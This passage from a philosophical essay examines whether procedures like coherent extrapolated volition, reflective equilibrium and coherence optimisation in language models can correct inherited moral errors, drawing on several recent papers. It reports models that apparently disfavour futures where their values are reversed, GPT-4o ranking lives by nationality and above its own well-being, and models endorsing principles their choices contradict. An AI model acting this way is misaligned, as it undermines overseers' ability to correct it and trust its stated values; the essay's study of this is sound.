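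Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion article, sets out the moral theory behind CEV. Suppose a pill would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds. On this theory, taking it would not make murder right, because what is right for you depends on where extrapolating your *present* mind would lead, and the pill only creates a new mind that wants something else. This protects people from future corruption. But the schoolmaster's upbringing resembles a pill he swallowed as a child, and the extrapolation starts from a mind that already contains its effects.

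### Nowhere else to start

Yudkowsky imagines a critic who thinks that most people are "rotten bastards" and that their extrapolated wishes would be no better. He replies that the critic must be comparing them with some picture of better people, which a human brain produced. If humans are the only source of better values, the AI has to get them from humans. Knight defended reflective equilibrium in a similar way.

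The reply shows that at least one human has the better values, but not that those values would prevail when the AI combined everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky accepts this, and imagines a case in which only 20 per cent of people care about being nice and the other 80 per cent would vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. In 2004 he called this a real possibility but still refused to change the procedure to prevent it, because programmers who kept adjusting the procedure until they liked the result would be imposing their own values. They could only decline to run it, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome.

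The later account adds a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them approve or reject the result, but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's interests if they had unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and the AI shuts down if they still reject the result. This safeguard would help if the contributors were kinder than the majority, but it wouldn't catch an error they shared with everyone else.

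A better reply to the objection is that people also want to correct their own values. They want to be fairer, kinder or less easily fooled, and CEV uses those wishes to determine how their other values should change. Fred's hatred of Steve was a bad starting value, but he already had the values he needed to reject it. CEV can therefore start with many bad values and end with good ones, provided that people's wishes about how to improve are good enough.

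But those wishes also have a history. The schoolmaster sincerely wants to be a better man, by which he means a firmer one, more like the elders who taught him, so making him more the person he wishes he were would make him worse. Yudkowsky guesses that most people in every culture have some yearning to be better in the sense he has in mind, but he calls his own evidence for this worthless. According to the companion article, even a sound moral argument need not persuade every possible mind. An AI that wants only paperclips can ignore all our arguments without making a mistake in reasoning. On this theory, as on Street's constructivism, a human value that survives every extrapolation is not an error.

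### Who is included

CEV includes all living humans and nobody else. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. If people ought to give animals a say, their extrapolated selves will realise this and arrange it, but if the programmers wrongly include animals at the start, the mistake may be permanent. Nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want, and it might be horrible. Someone who cares deeply about the welfare of wasps might still hesitate to let them help govern the world.

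These arguments prove too much, as the Arbital article recognises. The project's contributors could use them to justify extrapolating only themselves, on the grounds that their extrapolated selves would include everyone else if that were right. Similarly, if someone proposed extrapolating only men, few women would accept the assurance that well-informed men would look after them.

Yudkowsky therefore relies mainly on a political argument. Living people can support the project, oppose it or fight over it, and counting them all equally is an obvious compromise. Animals and the dead can't protest. But young children and isolated tribes can't affect the project either, and he includes them because ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the resulting world, and their relatives might object. The first two reasons also apply to many animals.

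People not yet born depend on the concern that living people feel for them. Including them directly would be hard, since the AI's decisions will affect who is born. An AI that planned for a trillion people would consider a different set of wishes from one that planned for a billion.

Even among living humans, equal weight is open to dispute. One reader objected in a comment on the article that it would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems unlikely to prevent conflict. The reader also noted that a rich person might want weights based on present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. CEV can't settle this, because the AI needs a list of people before it can work out what they want.

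### How to handle disagreement

The AI also needs a rule for combining conflicting wishes. One option is to adapt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and use their limited influence on what matters most to them. He designed it for a person torn between moral theories, but the delegates could instead represent people. A small group of vegans could then protect animals by using much of their influence on that issue, since few other people would gain much from hurting animals once an AI could provide for everyone.

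Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in one version. Bargaining requires some arrangement for what happens if the talks fail, and in Bostrom's original proposal a randomly chosen delegate gets to decide everything. Suppose that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to put everyone else in hell and that the rest would create heaven. Count heaven as 1 for an ordinary person, an empty future as 0 and hell as −100. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect

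0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to give the cruel 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Rare cruelty, which requiring agreement between people was supposed to filter out, would then decide the outcome. In a 2023 note added to the article, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random choice. Whether combining people's wishes removes independent errors therefore depends on the method the AI uses.

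When people don't agree, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. It would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips, which hardly anyone wants, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings. This is sensible for pizza toppings, but leaving a matter alone can favour one side. If the schoolmaster's town already forbids wives to own property and its people can't agree whether to repeal the law, an AI that does nothing leaves the law in force.

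### Whether people would converge

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree more than their present ones. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor thinking, and others come from impulses that would matter less to people if they were more like the people they wished to be. He also thinks that love adds up across people while hatred cancels out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone.

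The argument about hatred works best when the two sides are about equally strong. If a large majority hates a small minority, the minority has to rely on the rule that strong objections count for more than weak preferences. People who love everyone can also want incompatible things. A missionary may want to convert everyone because she loves them and believes unbelievers go to hell, while an equally loving atheist wants to free them from that fear. Learning whether hell exists would settle their dispute, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between someone who wants as many happy people as possible and someone who prefers a smaller population with deeper friendships.

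Reflection can also push people further apart, as it did with the doctor and the schoolmaster. Letting people grow up together might help, since they would hear one another's arguments. But they might also form factions, and the outcome could depend on who persuaded whom first.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect complete convergence. He thinks it unlikely that everyone is implicitly asking the same moral questions, and in 2004 he hoped mainly for "emergency first aid", such as preventing extinction. Convergence on that much seems likely to me, but much less likely on how many people there should be, what humans owe to animals, or whether to keep any religion.

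If the first attempt found no agreement, he would allow the programmers to try a few variations, such as extrapolating further. They would have to stop soon, because if they tried many procedures, they could easily find an agreement that was only a product of the search. The later account adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

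If people from very different cultures converged after reflecting separately, that would be good evidence that no single culture had produced the result, though evolution still might have.

### The moral graph

Nobody can run CEV, but researchers have tried a more modest procedure that also combines people's values by asking what would improve those values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive: a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol.

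GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider when it answered. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which lists the things a person attends to because they matter in themselves. For the girl's question, one card might include helping her find people with more life experience, and another helping her make her own choice. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

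Next, participants read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. They said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. They drew an arrow from one value to another if most participants agreed that the second was wiser in a given context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Only one small group of arrows formed a circle, which the researchers ignored.

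They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher if the values it improves on are also highly ranked. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgments raise D's rank.

About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others ranked higher. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. Some evidence also suggested that the graph could pick out relevant experience. Among 60 participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". That value rose in the PageRank order as the researchers included more people's judgments, but fell slightly when they counted only direct votes.

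Participants can recognise a value as wiser than their own even if they would never have thought of it themselves, so the outcome depends on more than how many people already hold each value. In the schoolmaster's town, a neighbour might read a story about a man who stops making decisions for his wife and starts asking what she wants, and agree that he has become wiser. The widow's experience could then influence people who would have ignored her in a vote.

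The results are weaker evidence that Americans agree about abortion. Participants described how to advise the girl, and people who agree that she should think carefully and talk to someone she trusts can still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph, and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by giving other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If they approved of that change too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than gains in wisdom.

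Klingefjord and colleagues see their method as an alternative to CEV, which they criticise for treating people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess. People can inspect a moral graph and trace each value to the participants who proposed it. The researchers also hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows, which humans could then check. These checks would catch changes that people find plainly bad, but not ones that appeal to a bias all the checkers share.

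The three researchers developed the idea further with a larger group in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They argue for "thick models of value", which represent the reasons for people's values and the connections between them as well as the order of their preferences. They object that anyone who idealises preferences by adding "full information" has to decide what that includes, and that the preferences can't settle this. In their view, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains how to balance the old one against another value. For example, respect for the person you are talking to might explain when honesty should give way to tact.

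They use the rejection of slavery to show why reasons matter. A model that contains only preferences would record that people once accepted slavery and later didn't, as if their tastes had changed. A thicker model could also record the general principles, such as the equal dignity of all people, that made the change an improvement. Recording such principles would help expose a shared error when people already accept a principle that counts against it but haven't applied it. But defenders of slavery also had principles, about natural hierarchy and the duties of masters, and a thick model of their values would have recorded those as well. If nearly everyone in a society accepted such principles, they could judge that a move towards slavery was wiser.

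Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical and leave open whether the moral graph would work with larger and more diverse populations. The original experiment included only Americans, and its designers wondered how it would go in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. Including people from those countries would probably produce more circles and fewer arrows, and it would better test whether a value seems wise only to people who grew up in the same culture.

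## Coherence procedures applied to language models

Researchers can test which judgments survive a different starting point much more directly in language models than in the people who built the moral graph, who can't be raised a second time. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. Developers choose that text, so they know roughly where the model's starting values come from. They can also run a procedure a hundred times from different starting points and, if the questions have known answers, count how many it gets right.

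Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and picks up their facts, mistakes and moral opinions. In post-training, developers adjust its answers, often by rewarding the ones people prefer.

### Coherence as predictability

Several methods make models more accurate without showing them any correct answers. For example, two copies of a model can debate a question, or a model can learn from its own earlier answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) that these methods work because they all search, exactly or approximately, for coherent answers. They call a set of answers coherent if the answers are easy to predict from one another, which is a statistical property and differs from the mutual fit discussed so far.

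The model that makes the predictions is called the prior. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the answers to a list of questions, then

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here P(a₂ | a₁) is the probability that the prior assigns to the second answer given the first. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so it is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more coherent the set. With the sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to record all the answers, so coherent answers can also be described briefly.

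Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions: which sauce someone has on burgers, and which they have with fries. The prior gives each combination the following probability.

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

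Mayonnaise for both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, about −1.74. Mustard and ketchup score log₂ 0.175, about −2.51. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, even though mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food, at 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative.

The most coherent answers are not always the most accurate, even when the prior is perfect. Suppose the table describes real diners and you guess what one of them eats. If you guess mayonnaise for both, you will get both right 30 per cent of the time and both wrong otherwise, which averages 0.6 correct answers. If you guess mustard and ketchup, each guess has a 35 per cent chance of being right, so you will average 0.7.

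Thousands of questions have too many possible sets of answers to compare, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. They start with any set of answers, pick a question at random, draw a new answer from the prior given all the other current answers, and repeat with another question. To favour coherence more strongly, they raise the probabilities to a power above 1 and rescale them before each draw. In the long run, the process visits the most coherent sets most often, provided it can reach every set from every other.

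In the sauce example, the process can't correct a start with mustard and ketchup. The prior gives mayonnaise on burgers a probability of zero as long as the fries come with ketchup or another sauce, so the process never reaches the most coherent pair. If the zeros were 0.001 instead, each new draw would have about a 1 in 350 chance of switching to mayonnaise. Squaring the probabilities to favour coherence would cut that chance to about 1 in 60,000. The process may therefore stay near its starting point for a very long time, and favouring coherence more strongly can keep it there longer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend favouring coherence only moderately.

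### A guarantee that depends on the prior

Qiu and colleagues also prove when coherence should help. Suppose someone knows the right answers to N questions, drawn at random from a larger collection. They choose the set of answers to the whole collection that best combines accuracy on those N questions with coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the whole collection that they get right is at least

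1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where G is twice the number of bits the prior needs to record the *true* answers, plus about 1.44.

With 1,000 known answers and a δ of 0.05, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 70 per cent if recording the truth takes 20 bits under the prior. The guarantee drops to 54 per cent at 50 bits, and at 250 bits the formula guarantees nothing. The person choosing the answers follows the same procedure each time, and the guarantee changes only because the truth is harder to predict from the prior.

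A more general theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that depends on how close the prior is to the true source, the probability distribution that the correct answers come from. The bound is highest when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is smallest. This divergence is zero if they are identical and grows as the prior gives less probability to answers that the source often produces. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available, because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

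For moral questions, it isn't obvious what the true source is. A model trained on the books and newspapers of the schoolmaster's town would be an excellent prior if the correct answers were whatever the townspeople would say, and making its answers more coherent should then bring them closer to local opinion. But if there is an independent truth about whether wives may own property, it would be a poor prior and the theorem would guarantee very little. The theorem therefore supports the first premise of the garbage in, garbage out objection, that the output depends heavily on the input.

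The theorem concerns only a lower bound in the worst cases, and Qiu and colleagues point out that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others in typical cases. It also assumes that some correct answers are available, whereas in practice people often maximise coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two approaches are equivalent under certain conditions, because a trained prior already contains information from its training data, but they have only an informal argument for this.

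### Better arithmetic and stranger prose

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave a small Llama model with a billion parameters 100 school arithmetic problems. In each round, they kept a random quarter of its answers as examples and had it answer the other problems again. They ran 40 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times with different problems. On average, the model's accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent, although nobody told it which answers were right. On 200 problems not used in the process, it rose from about 30 to 40 per cent.

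The average for each run's best round was higher still, at 45.9 per cent. That figure is inflated, because picking the best round requires the answer key, and the average would exceed the final score even if accuracy only varied at random. Meta, which makes the model, reports 44.4 per cent on the same kind of problem under different test conditions. The procedure therefore probably drew out an ability that the model already had.

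Pursuing coherence can also make answers worse. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the process had found answers that were coherent but poor. They reduced the problem by generating about half of the new answers from the examples used at the start of the run. In some runs, the text still began to seem unnatural to human readers after many rounds. They recommend stopping once accuracy or readability starts to fall, but this requires a way to measure either one other than by coherence.

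Another experiment shows how arbitrary the end point can be. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. After 2,048 rounds of resampling, it answered the science questions in the style of its answers to the emotional prompts. It called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, but they could have become just as alike if the emotional answers had become more scientific. Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the effect was especially clear, and that two others gave less consistent results.

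Qiu and colleagues also found a case in which coherence exposed falsehoods. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. When a very small model judged each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. The honest ones scored higher when they measured how much more probable a group of related solutions was together than separately. They explain that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with related material. This is plausible for lies about mathematics, where results are closely connected, but the schoolmaster isn't lying, and his beliefs about wives fit easily with everything else he has read.

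The choice of prior seemed to matter too. Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained models, chat models trained on human preferences, and models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers. They tested how well each prior's coherence scores matched the quality of eight other models. Using a larger prior improved the match most for pretrained models, then reasoning models, then chat models. They take this to mean that preference training pulls coherence away from truthfulness. That would be worrying, because preference training is one of the main ways developers give models their values. But the evidence is weak, because their stand-in for truthfulness was also a measure of human preference. They measured quality by ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer.

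### Coherent falsehoods

Qiu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this kind of search could settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the search starts from a pretrained model, which has learned many facts, and that a conspiracy theory contradicting those facts will be hard to predict from the rest of what the model has learned. The model's prior can be wrong on some questions, as long as it makes the true set of answers more predictable than the sets it would usually produce.

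They accept that the process may settle on coherent falsehoods if the prior doesn't meet this condition, and that nobody knows whether a prior contains enough information to single out the best set of answers. They support the reply with historical examples, including the rejection of slavery. They also suggest using a prior that developers have already aligned with human values, so that deceptive behaviour would be hard to predict and therefore incoherent. This would make a well-aligned model behave well more consistently. But a prior trained to favour wives' deference to their husbands would make equal treatment incoherent in the same way.

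The conspiracy reply works best when the training data contain far more evidence for the true account than for the false one, as with the shape of the earth and the causes of malaria. It works less well for a moral prejudice found in nearly all of the training data, because the model would assign a high probability to the prejudice and a low probability to criticism of it.

There is also little evidence so far that maximising coherence works better than other ways of preventing a model from merely memorising its training data. Qiu and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and they call their experiments preliminary.

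### Labels without a teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had already tested a closely related method, called internal coherence maximisation, on larger models. The model has to label a long list of claims as true or false. The method gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = α × (total log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

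The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Labelling two different answers to one sum as correct, for example, would be a contradiction. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks a claim, assigns the label that the model gives the highest probability based on the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

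Wen and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling the first and third claims false and the other two true involves no contradiction, but neither does the opposite labelling, just as a person can love suffering and still be consistent. The method chooses the first labelling only because the model has learned from human writing what people usually mean by "harmless".

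This explains why consistency alone does so much worse. The table compares models trained on external labels with models trained on labels the method found. The last column gives results for CCS, an earlier technique that relies on logical consistency. CCS also differs in that it uses the model's internal activity, so its reliance on consistency may not account for the whole gap.

| Task | Outside labels | Internal coherence maximisation | CCS |
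|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to arithmetic problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

For the first two tasks, the outside labels were the correct answers. For the third, each label came from one person, and the test counted a choice as correct if it matched the majority of four people. The method therefore matched the majority better than individual human labels did, which is a real achievement if the standard is agreement. But if most people shared a bias about what is harmless, a model that copied it would have scored higher.

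The method also coped well with a bad start. When Wen and colleagues made every initial label wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, because the search corrected the mistakes as it went on. This is limited reassurance for the schoolmaster, since there were only eight false labels and the model had already learned a great deal about the world. The schoolmaster's problem is closer to having a bad prior, which Wen and colleagues didn't test. When they started by giving every claim a random label, instead of labelling only a few, the search often got stuck.

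The mistakes that remain may also follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had its mistakes placed at random, and models trained on this set did worse. They suspect that the method's labels work better because they match the model's own concept of correctness. If so, the method removes independent errors but keeps any errors in that concept.

They also designed a task to defeat the method. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. It could recover ideas that were prominent in its training, such as truth and helpfulness, but not an individual's unusual taste. In the schoolmaster's town, it would probably recover his view of marriage much more easily than the widow's.

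Without the check for contradictions, the method nearly always failed on the third task because it gave every comparison the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but uninformative.

Finally, Wen and colleagues used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. A scoring model based on Claude 4 Opus rated it about equal to an assistant trained on high-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that human labels are better where there is a clear right answer. Developers could also use the method to label which replies best follow written principles, but Wen and colleagues say people would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

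### Consistent preferences about lives

In these experiments, researchers used coherence to improve a model's answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how coherent models' preferences already are, and then examined what those preferences were. They use "coherent" to mean complete and transitive, which are conditions that economists use.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model had to reply with only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always picked A would appear indifferent. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices using the formula

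P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if x is 1 unit better than y and the variances are 0.36 and 0.64, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. If utilities fitted to some choices also predict the others, the preferences are close to a single consistent ranking.

They found that larger models were more decisive, had fewer cycles like Ruth's and matched a fitted utility function more closely. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models' preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

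Consistency didn't make the preferences fair. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, and it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. Hardly anyone would have chosen these values deliberately, but no consistency test would show anything wrong with them.

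The exact exchange rates are less reliable than the general pattern. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × ln N + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the gap in b were half as large, the rate would be about three to one, so a fairly small error in the fit can change the rate greatly. The formula also implies that going from 1 life to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. That is an odd way to value lives, though Mazeika and colleagues report that the formula often fits the choices very well.

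More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, agreement among several models about whose lives matter most adds little independent support for that view.

### Whether the measurements reflect values

Other researchers doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to show which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, whether a model's views on some issues predict its views on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make it represent a particular culture. They report significant limitations in the surveys. An exchange rate between the lives of different nationalities could similarly depend on details of design,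 though they didn't study this.

Numerical judgments seem to be a particular problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model that reads a description of someone's preferences can put consistent numbers on the options for them. It finds that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could produce the model's average judgments. This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the judgments are about another person's preferences. But a model could choose consistently between options without making stable judgments of how much better one is than another, much as the students in the noise experiments could rank annoyances without knowing what price to put on them.

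Newer models still choose consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the measurement with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of its other choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. But the paper also reports behavioural experiments and describes a gap between these utilities and what the models do.

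This supports the finding that the rankings are consistent but weakens the case for calling them values. A man who consistently says in surveys that he prefers opera to football, but never goes to the opera when he has the chance, may be describing the kind of person he thinks he should be. If a model's preference for Japanese lives affected only its answers to forced choices, it would be less dangerous, and consistency would be weaker evidence that the model has values of its own.

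### Alignment training and reflective equilibrium

Some developers try to shape a model's values with a written set of principles, often called a constitution. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then learns from the results. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this kind of training closely resembles the method of Rawls and Daniels. Developers start with many unreliable human judgments in the training text, filter them, introduce general principles, look for cases in which the model behaves badly, and make further changes.

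The main difference Brophy identifies is that a firm judgment can overturn a principle in reflective equilibrium but not in training, which he describes as leaving the constitution's text fixed. A model may interpret its principles flexibly, as a court may reinterpret a constitution without amending it, but it can't remove a principle that leads to a terrible result. Brophy thinks training would be easier to justify if judgments could also revise the principles.

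This difference seems to me to undermine most of the comparison. Nadia gave up her principle that lying is always wrong because she was sure it was acceptable to lie to a burglar, whereas a model trained on that principle would learn to be honest even with burglars. The adjustment could go both ways if we count the developers as part of the process, since a careful company might revise the principles when it sees bad results. But the equilibrium would then belong to the developers, and their judgments would decide which results were bad.

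Brophy also hopes that background theories, for instance from psychology, will protect the process from biased judgments. Whether they do depends on which theories the process uses, as with the doctor's textbooks, and a model learns its background theories from much the same writing as its moral opinions.

### What a model's endorsement shows

Developers could ask a trained model to reflect on its values and say whether it endorses them. If it endorses them, they might seem to have passed the kind of test that idealisation procedures are meant to provide.

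Neuman (2026) suggests in *Justice After Identity* that a language model could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium. His reasons are that a model has no class, race or inherited wealth to protect, has learned the arguments of many kinds of people, and can compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments. But he warns of "alignment-induced consensus". A model may sound calm and wise because post-training rewarded it for acknowledging every side and recommending compromise, and its moderate answer can hide that people hold incompatible views.

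A model's endorsement of a principle is not reliable evidence of what it prefers. GPT-4o could appear to sincerely endorse the equal value of all human lives even though its choices between outcomes valued lives in some countries more than in others. Developers would learn from the endorsement which principle the model had learned to state, but they would need to observe its behaviour to find out whether that principle also guided its choices.

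Endorsement may also favour whatever values a model already has. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and added descriptions of a future in which its ranking had been reversed. Larger models tended to disfavour severe reversals more strongly. The researchers stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. But if a model generally prefers futures in which it keeps its present values, it will tend to approve of those values whether they are good or bad.

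If training would make a model endorse a principle whether or not it was good, its endorsement is not evidence that the principle is good, just as with any other debunked judgment. But suppose reflection has some independent effect, so that the model objects to 20 per cent of bad principles and only 5 per cent of good ones. If a principle was initially as likely to be good as bad, an endorsement raises the probability that it is good from 50 to about 54 per cent, but an objection lowers it to 20 per cent.

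So developers would learn more from a model that objects to its training than from one that approves of it. They would lose this evidence if they treated every objection as a fault and trained the model until it stopped objecting.

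## Testing whether a procedure has corrected anything

A model that objects to its training gives developers useful evidence because the training alone would probably have led it to approve. Someone testing an idealisation procedure likewise needs results that would be unlikely if the procedure had only made a person's values fit together. A sensible tester would run five checks, roughly in this order:

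1. Start from different values and see whether the results meet.
2. Plant a known error and see whether the procedure removes it.
3. Change the order of the steps.
4. Set aside some trusted judgments and see whether the result predicts them.
5. Try the procedure on questions whose answers people can check.

### Starting from different values

The starting values have to differ on the matter in doubt. If ten elders from the schoolmaster's town go through a procedure and all conclude that wives may not own property, the procedure has in effect been tested from only one starting point. A better test would include the widow and a visitor from a town where wives have always owned property.

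Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the procedure corrects errors about wives' property, and a 90 per cent chance that the participants will end up agreeing if it does. The ten elders would probably agree even if it doesn't, say with a chance of 80 per cent, so their agreement raises your confidence only to 53 per cent. If the participants had instead started so far apart that they had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing without correction, their agreement would raise your confidence to 82 per cent.

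Even a varied group may share a bias that nobody thought to vary. The schoolmaster, the widow and the visitor disagree about wives, but all three may have grown up believing that foreigners are dishonest. A procedure can also produce agreement without correcting any errors. For example, a procedure in which everyone adopts the opinions of the oldest person in the room would always pass this check.

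People can also misread a failure to converge. If there is an independent truth about wives' property rights, two people who end up disagreeing can't both have found it, but the procedure may still have done a lot of good, for example by freeing nine out of ten people from a prejudice and leaving the tenth unmoved. If "correct" means faithful to a person's own deeper values, two people can disagree without either being wrong. Simulated communities rarely settle on a single equilibrium, and that alone doesn't show that any of their members reasoned badly.

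### Planting an error

The tester can learn more by planting an error, because then at least one wrong answer is known in advance. The tester should also count what else the procedure removes. Suppose someone's opinions include ten planted errors and ten judgments that the tester has good reason to trust. If the procedure removes eight of the errors and one of the trusted judgments, the share of sound opinions rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If it removes eight of each, the share stays at 50 per cent, even though the procedure has removed just as many errors. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, the doctor dropped an isolated bad judgment and the schoolmaster dropped an isolated good one, so a tester who tried only the doctor's case would have greatly overrated the procedure.

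Planted errors are usually easier to find than the ones people grow up with. Coherence scores exposed false solutions to mathematics problems, but GPT-5 had written those solutions on request. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same method would detect deception that arose naturally or that someone had trained a model to carry out. A planted error is also recent and nothing else depends on it, whereas the schoolmaster's belief about wives is old and is supported by a principle, a library and the whole town.

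A fairer test would deliberately instil a prejudice from the start. It would be wrong to do this to a child, but developers could train a small language model on text in which every author distrusts left-handed people and the history, medicine and fiction all take that distrust for granted. They could then run a coherence procedure and see whether the prejudice survived. If it disappeared, that would be strong evidence against the "garbage in, garbage out" objection, at least for prejudices of that kind. If it survived, they could add a few honest records of how left-handed people behave and find out how many it took to remove the prejudice.

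### Changing the order

If a procedure gives different results when its steps are reordered, as it did for Clara and her two memoirs, at least one of the results depends partly on the order. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman report that changing the order of moral cases shifted professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, though philosophers ought to be good at moral reflection.

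The order of the cases also shifted the principles that philosophers accepted afterwards. For example, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46 per cent after the other. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. This shift is awkward for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher whose judgments and principles have both moved in the same direction will find that they fit.

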